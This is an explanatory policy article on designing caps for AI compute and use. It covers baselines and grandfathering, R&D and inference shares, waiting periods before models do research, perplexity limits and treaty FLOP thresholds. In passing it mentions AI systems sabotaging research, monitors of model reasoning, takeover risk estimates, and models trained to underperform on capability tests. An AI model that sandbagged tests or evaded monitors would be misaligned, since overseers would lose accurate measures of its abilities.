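# Caps on AI compute and AI use: how to set them, and how their baselines shape incentives

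## What a cap on AI compute or use is, and why caps are proposed

A cap on AI compute or use limits how much computing a developer, customer or country may own or run, or what they may use it for. Anyone who exceeds the limit needs a permit or pays a penalty. Governments already cap fish catches and factory emissions this way. Caps on AI entered mainstream politics in 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies asked for slower development and the government of California proposed a legal power to limit AI research done by AI.

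### Compute and what developers do with it

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, distinguishes two senses of the word "compute". The first is the hardware, meaning the chips and the equipment around them. The second is the work that the hardware does. A laptop is compute in the first sense, and the arithmetic it does to sort photographs is compute in the second.

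The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying a price of 3.49 by 1.2 to add tax. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The article compares the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. The totals for large AI models are so big that people write them as powers of ten. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to perform 10^25, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need less than twelve days.

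Training builds a model. To train a spam filter, for example, the developer's machines go through a million old emails and adjust the filter's internal numbers until it can tell spam from legitimate email. Inference runs the finished model, for instance when the filter judges a new email. R&D compute is all the compute the developer uses to improve its models. If it trains twenty small filters to find the best design and discards nineteen, the compute for all twenty counts as R&D compute. So does the compute used to run an AI system that writes code for its successor, although that work is technically inference.

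A single request to a model takes far less compute than a training run, but according to the same article, inference across hundreds of millions of users can use several orders of magnitude more compute in total than training. There is also no agreed way to measure training compute. Most estimates cover only the final large run, while the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the generation of artificial training data.

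### Caps, thresholds, chips and operations

Much of the existing law that mentions compute contains thresholds, which are easy to mistake for caps. A threshold is the level above which duties such as testing or reporting begin. The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets one at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. A developer whose model passes that level must evaluate it and report serious incidents, but may still finish training it, sell it and use ten times as much compute on the next one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using thresholds in this limited way because training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Some American drafts also take the developer's size into account. The bill described in *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* would place transparency duties on developers that train models above roughly 10^26 operations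 and earn more than $500 million a year.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, now before the US Congress, would pause every AI system trained with 10^25 operations or more, the same threshold the EU uses. Heffernan (2026) describes these terms in *Democrats' AI curbs are the dumbest idea in Washington*, which attacks the bill. The EU requires the developer of a system trained with 10^26 operations to complete tests and reports, whereas the American bill would pause the system.

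A cap can limit either the chips a company owns or the computing it does in a given period. A company with 10,000 chips that run half the time does the same work as a company with 5,000 identical chips that never stop. A cap of 5,000 chips would put only the first company in breach, whereas a cap on FLOP per year would treat them alike. A cap on ownership also lets a company rent more chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese developers used this loophole in US export controls by renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and that the Commerce Department addressed it in an interim rule on 16 November 2026.

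### The parts of a cap

Anyone who drafts a cap has to settle eight things. The example in the right-hand column is invented.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity limited | What the regulator counts | FLOP performed on AI chips |
| Level | How much the cap permits in total | 90 units |
| Baseline | The reference quantity behind the level or the shares | The 100 units that all firms together used in 2026 |
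| Shares | Who may use how much | Each firm gets 90% of its own 2026 use |
| Period | The time over which use adds up | One calendar year |
| Rule for revision | When and how the numbers change | The regulator resets the level every two years |
| Check | How the regulator learns what firms used | Quarterly reports, which an auditor compares with meter readings |
| Penalty | What going over costs | A fine for each excess unit |

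An allowance is the right to use one unit in one period. In this example, a firm that used 20 units in 2026 would receive 18 allowances.

The effect of a 10% cut depends on the baseline, and in a fast-growing industry the choice of baseline can matter more than the size of the cut. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. If a developer's total use grew at that rate, moving its base year from 2026 to 2024 would shrink its allowance to between a sixteenth and a twenty-fifth of what it would have been, a reduction of more than 90%. The rule for revising the cap also matters, because better algorithms let developers get more out of each operation, so a cap fixed in FLOP permits more capable models every year.

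### What the caps are for

Proposals for caps pursue three aims, and each calls for counting something different.

Most of the 2026 proposals aim to slow dangerous gains in capability. The main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors and progress speeds up beyond human control. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" as moderating when AI systems above a given capability level come into being within a jurisdiction. The natural quantity to cap for this purpose is R&D compute, especially the compute used by AI systems doing research. Compute used to answer customers' questions about recipes or tax returns is mostly irrelevant to this aim.

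People who want to reduce energy use and emissions have no reason to distinguish training a model from answering questions with it, because a kilowatt-hour puts the same demand on the grid either way. They would instead count electricity, emissions or the size of data centres. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, another bill before Congress, would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres, and Heffernan reports that one of its tests is a capacity above 20 megawatts. Its sponsors have other aims too, since the freeze would last until Congress passes laws on product approval, workers, power bills and more. Voters have gone further than Congress, passing more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). An energy cap does not hold compute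 steady, though. If next year's chips do twice as many operations per kilowatt-hour, the same electricity will provide twice the compute.

The third aim is to ration scarce capacity. For example, a chatbot subscription may let each customer send a fixed number of messages every few hours. This kind of cap needs to measure access at busy times, in chip-hours or requests. An annual total is nearly useless because chips that sit idle overnight don't shorten the queue in the afternoon. A government can also ease a shortage by increasing supply. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that California's advisers want to fund CalCompute, a public cloud service meant to widen access to AI.

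Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute lists limits on developers' access to electricity and water among the ways to bring about a slowdown. Such limits would probably slow the industry as a whole, but a developer could protect its research by turning customers away. Suppose a company moves a fifth of its chips from serving customers to automated AI research. Its research speeds up and its customers wait longer, but its electricity use hardly changes, so the shift would not show up under an energy cap.

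### Where matters stand in December 2026

The current debate took shape around an open letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause or name a mechanism, so the letter is evidence of demand for a way to slow AI development, but little evidence of demand for caps in particular. They argued that government action was needed because competition prevents any one company from slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Some signatories warned that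 a future system should not favour a few large companies over smaller ones.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI voiced similar views within days. Amodei compared the idea to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent, according to *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report in the Times of Israel. In the same report, Wachter considered the necessary coordination between companies and countries "highly unrealistic", and Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful laboratories in one country would be setting the limits for everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that includes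 speed limits on recursive self-improvement, but still rejected a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar replied that the country needed laws rather than blog posts and called for an outright ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

President Trump opposes both pacing and binding AI rules, and he can veto what Congress passes. Overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). The Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House by Lau and colleagues' count, so an override would need a good number of Republican votes. The administration has accepted some oversight, though. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House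 body has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and it describes government approval before release as the administration's existing practice.

As of early December 2026, neither federal nor Californian law caps the compute that a domestic developer may own or use. Other countries and states may differ, and local restrictions on data centres limit construction rather than computing. Two texts come close. One is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input, though that wording does not name it. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

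The other text is more specific. On 18 November the Governor of California released recommendations that include a power to cap recursive self-improvement (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). As Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, and the state could cap the fraction that goes to AI systems doing AI research if it judged the risk unacceptable. The legislature returns on 7 December. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has welcomed the plan but did not name the cap among the parts he praised. A law that California passes next year would by default take effect only in January 2028.

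A limit on the fraction of a company's compute used for automated research has the company's total compute as its baseline. A company that doubles its total may double its automated research and stay within the limit. Firms can also raise a limit that is based on their past use. Suppose a firm needs 80 units of computing this year, and the government announces that next year every firm may use 90% of what it used this year. If the firm runs only what it needs, its limit will be 72. If it runs worthless work on idle machines to bring its use to 100, its limit will be 90. A rival that held back out of caution will get less than 72. Economists call the free allocation of rights in proportion to past use grandfathering, and anyone designing a cap on AI this way has to consider how firms will change their use this year when it determines next year's limit.

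## Choosing what to limit

A regulator who bases limits on past use first has to decide what kind of use to count. Firms will then do more of whatever the regulator doesn't count. The table compares the main options.

| Limit on | What it restrains | What a firm would do more of | Aim it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of one training run | The largest new models | Smaller runs, further training of existing models, longer reasoning before each answer | Slowing capability gains, in part |
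| Chips owned | The size of the fleet | Renting chips, running them for more hours, buying faster ones | Saving energy, roughly |
| Total computing per year | All uses together | Whichever use the firm values most | Saving energy, roughly |
| Inference | Answers to customers | Training | Saving energy or easing queues |
| Share of compute spent on R&D | Research relative to everything else | Serving customers, enlarging the fleet, calling research something else | Slowing capability gains |
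| Age of the models that do research | Rapid self-improvement | Research with older models | Slowing capability gains |
| Measured capability | Models that score above a set level | Improvements that the score misses | Slowing capability gains |

### Training runs, chips and totals

A limit on the size of a single training run works best if bigger runs are the main source of progress, which they apparently weren't at OpenAI for several years. Developers first pretrain a large model to predict text, using an enormous collection of it. They then post-train the model on narrower tasks, such as following instructions or solving maths problems. A finished model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which takes extra compute each time someone uses it.

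In November 2026 OpenAI published pretraining scores for its models since GPT-3.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite coming out almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. A change in how the models divide up text may have distorted the scores. But if thezvi is right, a cap on pretraining runs would have missed most of the gains of those years. Even if a cap counted every stage of training, a developer could run many small experiments to find more efficient methods, then use them to get a better model out of the largest run the law allows.

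Limits on a firm's chips, or on its total computing in a year, cover all its uses of compute together. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of compute a year, 600 to serve customers and 400 for R&D. Under a cap of 800 units, it can choose which to cut. If its managers think they are in a close race, they may keep all 400 units for R&D and cut the compute that serves customers by a third, to 400 units. The advantage of such a cap is that the regulator does not have to know what each chip is doing, so the firm gains nothing by mislabeling its work.

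Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, object to the proposed ban on AI data centres because it is indiscriminate. It would slow AI research, but it would also stop new compute from contributing to economic growth or solving social problems. If a slowdown ever becomes necessary, they would have the government specify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks, then encourage firms to move compute and staff from that research into safety work and into spreading existing AI. Limiting the share of compute that goes to R&D is one way to force such a move.

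### A minimum for inference

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published a detailed version of this idea, written by Lifland and colleagues. Each leading developer would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, including training, experiments and any AI systems that do research.

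The developer with 1,000 units would therefore have to raise its service to customers from 600 units to 700 and use 250 for published safety research. If all 400 of its R&D units had gone to capability work, that work would shrink to 50 units, an eighth of its former size. The effective cut would be smaller, because safety research also helps a firm make its models more capable. Lifland and colleagues assume in their modelling that this benefit is worth another 5% of the firm's compute, or 50 units, so the developer would progress as if it had 100 units for capability work.

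They would also phase in the safety requirement, starting at about 5% of compute, which is low enough that little would be lost if firms in effect spent it all on capabilities. If the 70% minimum for inference already applied, the example firm would start with 700 units for customers, 50 for safety and up to 250 for capability work. More than half of the cut in capability work would come only when the safety share rose to 25%.

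Publication matters because much AI research improves safety and capability together, and an outside auditor would struggle to separate the two. A firm that used its 250 safety units for capability work would do all the work and give the results to its competitors. But if researchers have to reveal everything they use, they may avoid experimenting on the firm's best models and code, which would make the safety work less relevant. Lifland and colleagues would therefore let firms withhold some code, such as code revealing a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. A firm could also meet the requirement by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

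The requirement to serve outside customers has a loophole. A developer could sell 100 units of inference to a contractor, which would have the model solve thousands of programming problems, grade the answers and sell them back as training data. Those 100 units would count as serving a customer even though they were used for R&D, and they are twice the developer's whole allowance for capability research. The developer could also train on its records of ordinary customers' conversations. To prevent both, Lifland and colleagues would bar developers from buying AI-generated data from outside and from training on customer data or any other data they retain from serving customers.

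If the inference minimum rose to 100%, the proposal would amount to a pause. The developer would have to use all 1,000 units to serve customers or leave them idle, so it would have none left to train a new model. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap that a government could impose quickly while it prepares something better. Some progress would continue, since companies might generate and store training data before the pause, and their engineers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

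The authors call their proposals tentative and spent only "the better part of a week" working them out, so the percentages are best read as examples. They also note that any constant percentage limit adds most of its extra time while AI systems are still fairly weak. They would prefer to slow down later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research. A percentage limit also leaves developers with large fleets more compute for research.

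### A maximum for inference

Some proposals to save energy, including a cap-and-trade scheme, limit inference but not training, because inference can use far more compute in total. A firm can also respond to such a limit by, for instance, training a small model for longer so that it answers as well as a large one but uses less electricity per answer.

However, a firm can also respond by doing more research. If the example developer faced a cap of 500 units on inference, it could move the 100 units it no longer needed for customers into R&D. Its electricity use would stay roughly the same, and its compute for research would grow by a quarter. The cap would save energy only if the firm left those chips idle or bought fewer in future. Whoever writes such a cap also has to decide whether it covers a firm's own use of its models, since it would restrain automated research only if it did.

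One design caps inference and the other requires a minimum share of it, so a firm that faced both could comply only by using less compute overall. With inference capped at 500 units and required to make up at least 70% of the total, the developer could use no more than about 714 units. It would use 500 for customers, about 180 for safety research and about 35 for capability work, leaving 286 idle. Customers would lose a sixth of their service. A government that wanted both to save energy and to slow AI research should probably limit electricity directly and use the compute shares to restrain research.

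### Limits on which models may do research

A rule can also restrict which models developers use for research, instead of limiting compute. One of the five principles that Amodei proposed for legislation on 30 November is a waiting period before a new frontier model may help build later ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, he recommends 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic is starting with 14 days and may lengthen the period. Without a wait, a model could start work on its successor on the day its own training ends, and each generation might arrive sooner than the last. The Straits Times also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models already improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

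Anthropic's version applies to each new model that advances the frontier and to research meant to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that safety and security teams may use each new model immediately. Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

During the wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is usually only a little worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much this weakens the rule, using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress speeds up once AI systems do the research. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had argued in September for gaining an extra year or two, so on these figures the rule would fall well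 short of his own aim. These estimates come from a single forecasting model, and another might give quite different delays.

Lifland and colleagues suggest a similar rule with a much longer wait. Developers could use an AI model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Using a nine-month-old model sets a firm back more than using a two-week-old one. The rule has little effect if AI improves slowly, because the older model is nearly as good as a new one, but it holds developers back much more if AI systems start to improve each other rapidly. People who doubt that runaway self-improvement will happen might accept the rule because they would expect it to change little.

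The longer wait of nine months would probably also give the public a new model before the developer's own researchers could use it to build the next one. Companies now appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them, according to Fist and Khan. The wait would also delay the point at which an AI system taking part in AI research becomes capable of sabotaging it.

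Both rules require someone to decide which work counts as capability research. It is hard to say whether a new model breaks the rule if it repairs software that the safety and pretraining teams share. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic draws this line itself and that outsiders cannot see whether the company keeps to it. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could learn to recognise AI research with some practice. They would like to exempt safety work, but would drop the exemption if it proved too easy for firms to exploit. A legal waiting period would also need a definition of a new model, because a developer that updates its model every few weeks could argue that no single update was a significant advance.

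### Limits on measured capability

A regulator could instead limit how capable a model may become, whatever compute or research methods went into it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers agree on common limits based partly on a score called perplexity. A language model reads a text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Perplexity measures how well it does this. If the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability of one half every time, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. If it always gives that token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. For a text of N tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token:

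log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (the sum of ln p over all N tokens)

Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity, and lower is better for both. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives OpenAI's log-perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The score has since fallen below 0.8, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the models' uncertainty has fallen from the equivalent of about 2.7 equally likely options to about 2.2.

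Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities emerge mainly when models get better at prediction, whether people or AI systems did the research behind the improvement. He expects further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. The range is an extrapolation, not a proposed ceiling, and Business Standard reports that he did not name a first limit or a date. Developers would agree not to pass a limit until they had reached a stated safety milestone, such as a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

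He concedes four weaknesses, quoted in Mint's *Explained*. One is that developers test on different texts and train on different data mixtures, so their scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Once a model has seen the first half of a long word, the second half is easy to guess, so Anthropic's models get lower scores per token and would look closer to any common limit. Measuring per character would remove this difference, but the training data would still differ.

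For a cap, perplexity's main weakness is that it misses improvements made after pretraining. Written-out reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer that reached the limit could stop pretraining and move its compute to post-training, just as it could under a cap on the size of training runs. GPT-5.2 could have complied with a perplexity limit set only slightly below GPT-4's score.

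Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model. Near the minimum, a tiny fall in the score may mean a large gain in ability, so a slightly looser limit could permit a far more capable model. He therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. Amodei also proposes capability thresholds. According to Parekh's summary, these would block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities.

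Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk itself. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep that chance below a maximum. In their example, the government accepts a total risk of around 40%, compared with 75% at full speed. With three leading companies, the 40% comes to about 1% per company per month. They admit this is enormously high compared with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour that American regulators allow for aircraft. A risk limit would reward a firm for choosing a safer algorithm that needs ten times as much compute, whereas a compute cap would penalise it. However, the risk is hard to quantify. METR already publishes risk assessments of AI companies with their cooperation, but its report contains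 no quantitative estimates.

### Whether compute can stand in for risk

The case against using compute to measure risk is strong. As algorithms become more efficient, a fixed amount of compute becomes more dangerous. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from such efficiency gains. Risk also depends on the purpose of the work. A firm that uses 250 units of compute to test safeguards poses a different risk from one that uses the same amount to let AI systems redesign their successors.

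Defenders of compute limits can reply that developers can count compute before a model exists. Before a training run starts, a developer knows how many chips it has reserved and for how long. It can measure perplexity only once training is under way, and as PYMNTS notes, developers often learn what a new model can do only after they have built it. By then the developer could already be using the model for research, or someone could have stolen it. Compute also still drives much of AI progress. According to Exame, Pachocki attributes OpenAI's faster pace in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing capacity, and less to automation.

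Measuring compute also requires less judgement than assessing risk. Lifland and colleagues point out that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, and that nobody could prove an assessor was biased. A compute rule would apply equally to all the leading companies, and people could more easily notice if an official let one of them break it. Companies can also manipulate capability tests, for example by training a model to do badly on them. Auditing compute shares still takes some judgement, because an auditor has to distinguish compute used to serve customers from compute used for research, but that is easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

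Both sides' arguments are compatible with using both kinds of measurement. Compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular model is, but a regulator can limit it in advance. Capability tests come later but are a better guide to the danger. Lifland and colleagues therefore propose enforcing their limits through compute shares and tightening or relaxing the shares as capability changes. To measure capability, they suggest something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, with some private tests included so that companies cannot prepare for all of them.

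## Setting the level and changing it over time

Before a regulator can tighten or relax a compute limit, it needs a number to start from. A simple formula connects the size of a training run to the hardware behind it:

computing done (FLOP) = number of chips × speed of one chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × time (seconds)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. It falls short of 100% because chips have to wait for data from memory and from one another. A regulator that knows which training runs it wants to prevent can use the formula to work out how many chips anyone may keep without supervision.

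### Sixteen chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Any networked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

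An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the 8-bit number format that developers increasingly use for training. An unmonitored site with 16 H100s at 50% utilisation would therefore perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. Its owner could pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would have to run every chip for about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP and train a banned model.

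One online commenter objected that 16 chips was too few. The largest training runs at the time took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and at the H100's slower 16-bit speed of 10^15 operations a second, such a site would need about 1,980 years to complete one:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds

The 8-bit format would halve this to about 990 years. Because runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the commenter suggested a limit of 64 H100s, which would need about 50 years to match a frontier model even if algorithms became ten times as efficient. The arithmetic is right, but MIRI wants to prevent runs 500 times smaller than that, and 64 H100s would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in six months.

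The disagreement is therefore about the 10^24 limit. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends it mainly by arguing that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model. Researchers can predict how a model's perplexity will fall as training compute grows, but only if the algorithms and data stay the same, and they can't reliably infer a model's abilities from its perplexity. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the driver should brake. It also expected the treaty to take one or two years to come into force, during which algorithms would improve.

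Some existing models took more compute to train than the limit allows. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using such models, but could train them further with at most 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which also set limits below what its members already had and forced them to scrap dozens of warships.

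MIRI set the limit at 16 H100s for practical reasons. Very few individuals own that many, so hobbyists would rarely break the rule by accident. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, because governments can probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips but would struggle to find one with fewer than 100. MIRI concedes that even a group of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably.

### A thousandfold disagreement

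*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Only four of them, by Scher, Al Ramiah, Miotti and Aguirre, give figures, and the compute thresholds above which they would ban training differ by up to a factor of a thousand.

| Proposal | Bans training above | Limit on speed | Oversight starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s outside monitored sites | 10^22 FLOP |
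| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | Not specified |
| Miotti | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s |

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) chose a limit that no model had yet reached. He wants the cap as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and would use legal liability and licensing to control the risks of weaker systems. MIRI would rely almost entirely on the cap and a ban on some kinds of research, so it needs a much lower limit.

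Aguirre would also limit how fast an AI system may run, because a system that thinks hundreds of times faster than people would be hard to control even if its answers were no better than theirs. His limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. A cluster running at that speed would reach his limit on total compute in 116 days.

The two limits of 10^27 FLOP may not be equally strict, because strictness also depends on what counts towards the limit. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Aguirre would count all the compute that contributed to a model's output. If a developer trained a small model on text written by a large model, the small model's total would include the compute used to train the large one. Compute used for discarded experiments would not count.

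### Why a constant cap loosens

Even the gap between MIRI's limit and Aguirre's would not last long if algorithms kept improving. If efficiency tripled each year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about six years would produce a model as good as one that takes 10^27 FLOP today.

Effective compute measures this. It is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, a cap of *C* operations permits the following amount after *t* years:

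effective compute = C × g^t

If the effective compute from a given amount of physical compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a fixed physical cap allows ten times as much effective compute after ln 10 ÷ ln *g* years. To keep effective compute constant, a regulator has to divide the physical cap by *g* every year, cutting it by a fraction of 1 − 1/*g*.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a fixed cap permits ten times as much | Yearly cut needed to hold it steady | Effective compute under a 10^24 cap after two years |
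|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | 3.9 years | 44% | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| 3x | 2.1 years | 67% | 9 × 10^24 |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 83% | 3.6 × 10^25 |

The threefold rate is a 2024 estimate for language models by Ho and colleagues, which MIRI cites. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval was about 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to 1.8x to 5.3x a year. MIRI adds that more recent data suggests a much faster trend. The sixfold row shows the effect of a rate slightly above that interval. Aguirre cites a rate of 2.5x for image recognition and warns that a compute limit would not stay useful for very long if that rate also held for the most capable AI systems.

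Training DeepSeek-R1 took four times as much compute as MIRI's proposed treaty allows. If training becomes three times as compute-efficient each year, developers could train a model as good as R1 within the limit after about 15 months. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, they could do it after nine months. MIRI expected the treaty to start in one to two years, so most of its safety margin could be gone by the time it takes effect.

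Yearly cuts to the cap can offset the gains only for a while. If a cap of 10^24 FLOP were cut by 67% a year, it would fall below 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 H100s can do that much computing in a week. Soon afterwards the cap would start to restrict hobbyists and computing that has nothing to do with advanced AI. Faster chips would make this happen sooner, since a few of them, and eventually perhaps a single one, would match 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose restricting research on algorithms and allowing monitored runs to use only approved techniques. Without such restrictions, a cap on compute can probably hold capability steady for several years, but not for decades.

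A threshold for reporting duties may need to rise over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025. A threshold always set at a tenth of the largest run to date would instead catch 14 to 16 new models each year. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends aiming at the 10 to 20 most advanced models. An agency that wants to supervise only those models should raise its threshold as training compute grows, whereas one that wants to hold capability steady should lower its cap. Tying a cap to the largest run would work poorly, because whoever trained the biggest model would raise the limit for everyone else.

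### Three ways to revise the level

The simplest approach is to publish a schedule. A law could cut the cap by 67% every January, and companies would know years ahead how much compute they could use. But the efficiency forecast behind the schedule may be wrong. If algorithms improved sixfold a year instead of the forecast threefold, the effective limit would double every year despite the cuts. If they improved only 1.8-fold, it would shrink by 40% a year and restrict companies more than lawmakers intended. The rate may also change suddenly. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki thinks AI-driven research could bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

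A formula could adjust the cap to what models can do. For example, if the government wanted scores on a capability index to rise by no more than five points a year, the law could cut the cap by a tenth for every extra point. This would correct forecasting errors automatically, but only after developers had trained the models that revealed them. It would also give companies a reason to hide what their models can do. And abilities may not grow in step with the score. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved maths problems for over a year before answers to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another, following an upgrade to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Nobody had known in advance that this would happen near 0.76.

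Pachocki's common limits would change when developers reach a safety milestone, whatever the date. The advantage is that if safety research is slow, the limit automatically lasts longer. But someone has to judge whether developers have reached a milestone, and a company waiting to train its next model has a strong incentive to say they have.

The alternative is to let an official or a committee decide. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it there. If the council deadlocked, the old limit would return, and it would allow more capable models as algorithms improved. A safer design would lower the cap on a schedule by default and require both countries to agree to stop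 the reductions.

Periodic reviews are also slow compared with the technology. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a treaty proposed by Miotti and Wasil whose members would meet at least once a year to review the limit. If efficiency tripled each year, the effective limit would triple between annual meetings. Some plans leave open how decisions would be made. According to the critical essay *AI 2040*, Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, explains in detail how each country could see the other's compute but contains no real decision procedure.

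Companies that limit themselves have the most discretion. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), and Amodei says it will wait longer if he is dissatisfied with progress on security. This discretion lets the company respond quickly, but nobody outside it can hold it to a particular date or standard.

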